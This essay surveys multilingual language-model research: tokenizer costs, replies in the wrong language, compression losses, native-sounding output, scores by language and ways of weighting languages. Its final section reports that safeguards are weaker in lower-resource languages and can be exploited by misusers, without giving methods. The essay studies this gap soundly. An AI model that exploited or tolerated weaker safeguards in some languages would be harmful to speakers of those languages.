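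Twenty-three languages are about 0.3% of the world's 7,000. The ten are the seven in class 5, the best-resourced class, plus three from class 4. Billions of people speak them, so improving quality in these languages is worthwhile. But the model does little for people whose language lacks even a keyboard layout, and those people were central to Ruder's societal reason in 2020. Commercial incentives can correct a bias towards English and still do little for languages in the lower classes.

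Ruder's new argument from this period is about price. Companies usually charge per token, so a tokenizer that splits a language into more tokens makes the same text more expensive. According to Cohere's comparison, OpenAI's tokenizer produced 1.67 times as many tokens as Cohere's for the same Japanese text. At equal prices per token, that text would cost 67% more to process with OpenAI. To match Cohere's bill, OpenAI would have to charge about 40% less per token (1 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 0.6).

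The arithmetic is correct, but the figure comes from a company comparing itself with a competitor, and it doesn't show how Japanese compares with English. Ruder also cited Ahia and colleagues, who call it a "double unfairness" that speakers of badly served languages pay more for worse results. The higher price follows from the token count, but the effect of tokenizers on quality is less clear.

### Replies in the wrong language

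In *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* (2024), Ruder argued that popular benchmarks had become unreliable because models memorise public questions and developers optimise for them. Ruder recommended testing models on what people use them for. As of June 2026 this was the newsletter's latest post, so the main sources for Ruder's later views on language are papers and talks. In a February 2025 talk, *Multilingual LLM Evaluation in Practical Settings*, Ruder applied this advice to the everyday problems of models that reply in the wrong language and models that companies have compressed to save money.

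*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which Ruder co-wrote at Cohere, tested the first problem with 7,100 prompts in 15 languages. A reply passed only if a language detector found every line to be in the right language. When the prompt was in the language the user wanted, Meta's Llama 3 passed 46.0% of the time overall, 31% in German and 0% in Korean. Command R+ passed 99.2% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 99.3%. Asking in English for a reply in another language was harder, and the best model passed 95.4% of the time.

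The cause was mostly the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Across six languages, five of them written in non-Latin scripts, Llama 3 passed 94.7% of the time before this training and 12.1% afterwards. To confirm this, Marchisio and colleagues trained Cohere's base model in two ways. English-only instructions lowered its pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while a mixture with 10% multilingual data raised it to 98.3%.

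They also found that models tended to switch to English when several likely candidates for the next token had similar probabilities. Making the choice among candidates less random therefore helps. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) later traced failures to neurons in a model's late layers and reduced the failures by editing those neurons.

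This best illustrates Ruder's 2022 remark about side-effects. Llama 3 could write Korean, but its developers had trained it to answer in English. The problem was easy to fix, and Llama 3.1 passed 99.0% of the time. A pass means only that the reply is in the right language, and it may still be wrong or clumsy.

### What compression costs

Companies often compress models by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. In the simplest version, a program divides every parameter by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. With *N* bits, the step is the largest absolute value divided by 2^(*N*−1) − 1. If the largest parameter is 0.7 and *N* is 4, the step is 0.7 ÷ 7 = 0.1, so 0.34 is stored as 3, which the model later converts back to 0.3. Compression makes models practical to run where computing power is scarce, but it would help people there less if it did the most damage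 to the languages they speak.

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, again including Ruder, examined four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024). In their headline result, quantizing the largest model to 4 bits lowered its Japanese scores by 1.7% on automatic tests but by 16.0% according to human raters. The French figures were 0.3% and 16.6%.

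These percentages are not on the same scale. The automatic figure is a drop in test scores. The human figure comes from raters who saw a reply from the original model and one from the compressed model and picked the better. A fall of 16.0% means that the compressed model won 42% of the time, when two equally good models would each win 50%. Converted in this way, the results for all five languages are:

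| Language | Wins on hard prompts | Wins on easier prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Japanese | 42.0% | 51.3% |
| English | 46.3% | 45.0% |
| Spanish | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| Korean | 47.7% | 46.0% |

With about 150 prompts in each set, chance alone can move a win rate by eight points either way. Only the French and Japanese win rates on the hard prompts are that far from 50%. On the easier prompts, Japanese raters slightly preferred the compressed model, and it did worse in English than in any other language.

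Marchisio and colleagues make a good case that automatic tests miss some of the damage, but they have less evidence that compression harms some languages more than others. On automatic tests, languages in non-Latin scripts lost more than those in Latin script, 1.9% against 0.7% under the crudest 4-bit method. The human ratings show no such split, as French suffered most and Korean did as well as Spanish. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports the finding in its title for another common method, which uses a sample text to decide which parameters to store most precisely. None of these results cover languages with very little training data, where Marchisio and colleagues expect more damage.

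### Sounding like a native speaker

At Meta, Ruder turned to whether models' replies read as if a local had written them. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, each with a pair of model responses. They wrote prompt templates in English, and native speakers from each region translated them and filled in local details. One template asks how to request a second helping politely at a family gathering in a given country. At least three people rated each response from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy.

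This comes closer to Ruder's original cultural reason than Global MMLU does, because knowing table manners is the kind of common sense Ruder had in mind in 2020. It still starts from English templates, and its 47 varieties include several forms of English and Spanish.

Human ratings are expensive, so Whitehouse and colleagues also trained language models as judges. They used one judge's scores to improve a small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared the new version with the original in ten of the better-resourced languages. The new version scored 0.86 points higher with a different automatic judge, but 0.36 points higher with human raters. The raters did prefer the new version, choosing it in 56% of comparisons and the original in 35%, but the automatic judge overstated the improvement, perhaps because automatic judges give high scores to an exaggerated native style.

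The reliability of such judges also varies by language. The trained Qwen3-4B judge matched human verdicts on which response was better, or whether the two were tied, 82% of the time in Turkish. In Bangladeshi Bengali it matched them 38% of the time, not far above the one in three expected from guessing randomly among the three verdicts.

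## Whether general-purpose models will close the language gap

Ruder assumes that someone has to work deliberately on languages other than English. Optimists about scale expect general-purpose models to serve most people without such work as the models improve. Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist, objects for a different reason. He argues that many communities do not need the standard set of tools in their language and should decide for themselves what gets built.

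### The case for scale and translation

The optimistic view relies on cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of an ability that a model learned mainly from data in another. A model that has learned chemistry from English text needs only enough Bengali to understand the question and phrase the answer. Each improvement in the general model helps all its languages at once, and the curse of multilinguality is weaker in larger models. The next general model may outperform tools that a laboratory spent years building for one language. The Kalamang test gives this view some support, since Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to a dedicated human learner in a language that Google had not designed it for.

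When a model handles a language poorly, software can translate the question into English and translate the model's answer back. According to Ruder, Google Translate covered 133 languages by 2022, and Google and Meta had both described how they might extend translation to a thousand more. On this view, a language needs one good translation system rather than a separate dataset for every task.

Translating a question into English and the answer back helps only if it loses less than the model loses by working in the original language. Suppose each translation preserves the meaning with probability *t*, and an error in either direction spoils the answer. The model then retains *t*² of its English score. If it scores 80% of its English level when working directly in a language, translation helps once *t* exceeds about 0.89. If it scores 98.5%, *t* must exceed 0.992. Translation can therefore help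 most in languages where the model is weak, but these tend to have little data, so translation is weak in them too.

Ruder accepts much of this. His proposed adapters start from a large general model, and he reported in 2022 that English-centred models did best when users translated their input. He disagrees about languages that lack the data that both transfer and translation need. According to NLP News, about 1,500 languages have usable text on the web, which leaves some 5,500 with little or no presence there. A bigger model trained on the same web won't learn much about those languages.

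### Bird's objection

Bird set out the opposing view in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). Researchers usually describe a small language as short of resources and propose to supply what is missing, such as a speech recogniser, translator and chatbot. Bird objects that outsiders have then decided what the language is for. In a 2022 paper that Ruder cites, Bird distinguished standardised languages, such as English, from local languages, which people mostly speak within their own community, and contact languages, such as creoles, which they use with outsiders.

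Many speakers of a local language also speak a contact language, and may already use it at the clinic or the bank. A chatbot in the local language might add little for them, while speech recognition that understood the regional creole could help them a lot. The lack of a tool is not in itself a harm. Joshi and colleagues put Warlpiri in their lowest class for data, but we can't learn what Warlpiri speakers want by counting datasets.

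In the Kalamang post, Ruder agrees that many under-represented languages have no written tradition or standard spelling, which limits the use of text-based tools. He calls contact languages and regional varieties a promising area and wants evaluations designed around communities' needs. In his 2022 post, he also asks how developers can guarantee appropriate ownership of data and let speakers take part. He points to groups such as Masakhane, an African-language research network that involves community members at every stage of some projects.

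Ruder still proposes a technical remedy for spoken languages, which is to build models that handle speech as well as text. Speech technology covered a limited number of languages when he surveyed it. OpenAI's Whisper recognised speech in 96 languages, Google's speech-to-text service supported more than 125, and the volunteer-built Common Voice collection held recordings in 100. Models trained jointly on speech and text did much better on speech tasks but worse on text-only tasks, because they lacked capacity. Even if speech technology reached every language, that would not answer Bird's question of who chose it.

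Bird's position also has difficulties. People can't easily judge a tool they have never seen, and Ruder notes that some speakers don't know a keyboard for their language exists. Communities also disagree internally. For example, a teenager may want to text in a language that older speakers regard as purely spoken. And communities would find it hard to exercise a right to decide over general-purpose models, because developers can collect online text without asking. Bird's objection is strongest for small, mainly spoken languages and much weaker for Yoruba or Bengali, which have many millions of speakers and established writing systems.

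### Scores by language

Recent results favor the scale view for large languages. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's Global MMLU scores in 14 languages as percentages of that model's English score. An earlier version of the page has comparable figures for models from 2025.

| Language | Opus 4.1 (2025) | Opus 5.5 (2026) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Fable 5.2 (2026) |
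|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.3% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 96.8% | 99.2% | 92.4% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 95.7% | 98.6% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 96.3% | 52.7% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

Spanish has the best score, or ties for it, in every column, and Yoruba has the worst. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 5.5, the shortfall in Yoruba fell from 19.7 points to 3.7. The two versions of the page use different translations of the test and different reasoning settings. These differences may explain part of the change, but probably not most of it, because Spanish moved by only 1.2 points.

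Fable 5.2's remaining gap is too small to interpret. The Yoruba gap is 1.5 points, and Anthropic excluded up to 1.7% of the questions from any score because they went unanswered or its safety filters blocked them. Anthropic also ran the models at maximum reasoning effort, which costs more than ordinary use.

The gap is much larger in the cheaper model, Haiku 5.5, which scores 13 points lower in Yoruba than in English but only 1.9 points lower in Spanish. Someone who chooses a small model to save money therefore gives up more performance in Yoruba than in Spanish, and may also pay for more tokens per sentence. Many speakers of low-resource languages live in poorer countries, so the scores of cheap models are probably a better guide than Fable's to the performance they will get.

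Results for Google's and OpenAI's models support the same conclusion, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested. In Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, an independent test on a shortened version of Global MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 93.2% over 16 languages. That average could still include a weak language, since fifteen scores of 94% and one of 81% would produce it. On Artificial Analysis' multilingual index, the same model scored 94 in both Hindi and French, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91 in Hindi and 93 in French.

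OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessor o3 suggests how such gaps can narrow. MultiLingual's *GPT-5* reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 in Arabic and four large European languages, but marginally better in eight others, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The models had little room to improve in their strongest languages.

Models can close the language gap on translated exams well before they close it in everyday use. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages*, OpenAI thought existing multilingual tests were either saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top to be told apart, or too focused on translation and multiple choice. It therefore had experts write 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten areas of Indian culture and everyday life, along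 with the criteria for grading the answers. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* reports that the company's models had improved significantly but still had "substantial room for improvement".

### Beyond multiple choice

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The test covered translation, language puzzles, open-ended writing and summarising across 30 languages, and models also graded one another's work. The organisers wanted an alternative to translated MMLU, which some developers use as their only evidence of multilingual ability. No outside team submitted a valid system, so the organisers ran 20 popular models themselves.

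The puzzles give the scale view unexpected support, because English instructions did not make them easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4. The puzzles come from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, where students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples, and the organisers posed them in 15 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 36.3 points out of 100, with 40.9 when the instructions were in Korean and 38.3 when they were in English. Claude 4 scored 35.5 in Portuguese and only 24.6 in English, its worst language. Kocmi and colleagues warn that rerunning the test in a single language might produce equally large swings.

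The results were different for writing, where human evaluators rated replies in ten languages from 1 to 7. GPT-4.1, the best model overall, scored 6.24 for following instructions and 5.94 for naturalness. The gap between strong and weak models was also widest for naturalness. Naturalness was the weakest aspect of summaries too, partly because models ignored the requested dialect or left quotations untranslated. This fits Ruder's later work on MENLO, which treats sounding like a local as a separate skill. But the evaluators' ratings are averages over languages, so they don't show how much more natural the same models sound in English.

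Translation quality varied most where data were scarce. Gemini 2.5 Pro held its rank when translating from English into Maasai, an East African language, while GPT-4.1 dropped sharply. Ranks only compare models with one another, so even the best Maasai translation may be poor. The organisers had no automatic measure known to be reliable for Maasai or for Bhojpuri, an Indian language, so they scored translations by counting overlaps with a human translation. Human raters also found that models mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, when translating into Egyptian Arabic. The automatic ranking had understated this failure.

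All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the budget covered human ratings for only some tasks, languages and replies, so the results are poor evidence of what current models can do. They are more useful as evidence about testing methods, because a multiple-choice exam would not have revealed the problems with dialect and naturalness.

Better scores also do not prove that scale alone produced them, since developers can design models for other languages as well as make them bigger. In *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) tested one such design choice, the range of languages a tokenizer is built for. They trained models mainly on one of three regional groups of languages: European, Asian, or Middle Eastern and Indic. They gave some models a tokenizer built only for their own group. They gave the others a tokenizer built for all 62 languages in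 the study, and moved 5% of those models' training data from English to languages outside the group.

The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on a mixture that included the outside languages. An automatic judge compared the replies with reference answers, and models with the broad tokenizer won 18.9 percentage points more often in those languages. They also adapted more than eight times faster. The broad tokenizer did little harm in a group's own languages, where the largest loss was 1.6 points on a reading test. It still helped considerably when the original training data contained none of the outside languages.

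On the scale view, this kind of effort is unnecessary. It takes few resources, but developers have to choose it before the most resource-intensive part of training begins, when they may have no plans to sell in those languages. The benefit is also smaller for languages that the original design covered less. For seven languages absent from both the tokenizer and the original training, such as Kazakh and Sinhala, the gain was at most five points.

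### Which average counts

Whether the gap looks nearly closed depends on how one averages over languages. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig proposed a measure in 2022 that makes the choice explicit. For a given task, let *u*ᵢ be the quality of the best available system in language *i*, scaled from 0 to 1, and let *n*ᵢ be the number of speakers. The overall utility is

U = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where wᵢ = nᵢ^τ / Σ nⱼ^τ

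The exponent τ sets how much speaker numbers matter. Every speaker counts equally at τ = 1 (demographic utility), and every language counts equally at τ = 0 (linguistic utility).

If three languages have 900 million, 99 million and 1 million speakers, and their systems have quality 1, 0.5 and 0, demographic utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0 ≈ 0.95. Linguistic utility is (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5. At τ = 0.5, halfway between the settings for these two measures, utility is about 0.85.

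Which improvement counts for more also depends on the average used. Raising the smallest language's score from 0 to 1 adds 0.001 to demographic utility, while raising the middle one's from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.0099, almost ten times as much. The first change adds more to linguistic utility, 0.33 compared with 0.03.

By Joshi and colleagues' figures, the 53 languages in classes 3 to 5 have 5.2 billion of the 7.5 billion speakers counted. A technology that worked perfectly in those languages and in no others would therefore have a demographic utility of 0.69. Its linguistic utility would be only 0.02, because it would cover 53 of the 2,485 languages counted.

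In his 2022 post, Ruder reported the same pattern in the real data. Most tasks scored higher when languages were weighted by number of speakers, and scores were very low when all languages counted equally. He thought the low scores might be too pessimistic, because the calculation covers only languages that have test data, and a system may work tolerably in a language nobody has tested. Ruder suggested predicting performance in such languages from results in others, which would widen the coverage but make the scores depend on the predictions.

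The scale view is most convincing when progress is measured by demographic utility, which weights languages by number of speakers and so gives little weight to the ones the scale view neglects. That weighting makes sense if the aim is to give as many people as possible a useful tool, since a language with a hundred million speakers should then count for more than one with a thousand. Linguistic utility, which weights all languages equally, suits the aim of supporting the world's range of languages. It would rate a tool for a language with a handful of speakers as highly as one for Bengali.

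Neither average accounts for the other languages that people speak. A bilingual person with a good system in one language is better off than a monolingual person with none, but the formula gives them equal weight as speakers of the language that lacks a system. Bird could add that both averages count a missing tool as a loss even if no speaker wants it. The number of people who have no adequate tool in any language they speak might be a better measure for Ruder's societal argument.

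### Safety and the benefit to speakers

A model can score well in a language and still do little for its speakers, or harm them. Ruder's 2022 post calls for data with practical uses and names two companies that apply language technology to local problems. BarefootLaw provides legal help in Uganda, and Nokwary works on access to financial services in Ghanaian languages. Ruder does not report how many people either company reaches. But both begin with a local need, which partly answers Bird's objection. A general-purpose model could make such services cheaper to build.

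Better capability could make safety problems worse. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, argue that developers test and train models for safe behaviour mainly in English. They cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave harmful and irrelevant replies more often in lower-resource languages than in well-resourced ones. Speakers of lower-resource languages can then encounter harmful output by accident, and people who want to misuse a model can exploit the weaker protection.

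Safety training may transfer between languages just as knowledge does, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But capability scores don't show whether safety transfers. A model that answers exam questions almost equally well in Yoruba and English may not refuse dangerous requests equally well in both. If safety transfers less readily than knowledge, a model becomes more useful for harmful purposes in a language before its safeguards in that language catch up.

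Peppin and colleagues also expect the gap to sustain itself. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and this text is better in languages that models already handle well. Developers also use models as judges of other models' output, and these judges are less reliable in low-resource languages, so developers may miss both failures and improvements. The paper comes from Cohere, which sells multilingual models and has an interest in the conclusion. Recent scores in Yoruba and Swahili count against the prediction that the gap will widen, at least for knowledge tests. The concern about judges has better support, since WMT25 found that even strong judges often disagreed with people about individual replies.

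The paper recommends extending the Bender rule from research papers to products, so that developers state which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each. The French company Mistral, for example, claimed support for only a few languages, but speakers of many others relied on its models. Peppin and colleagues want published safety reports to cover languages in the same way, so that buyers and governments can see in which languages nobody has tested the safeguards.

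Such tests need fluent speakers, however large the model is. During Cohere's Aya project, which recruited volunteers around the world to write training data, 35 people began contributing in Burmese but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Power cuts and poor internet connections interrupted the work of volunteers elsewhere.
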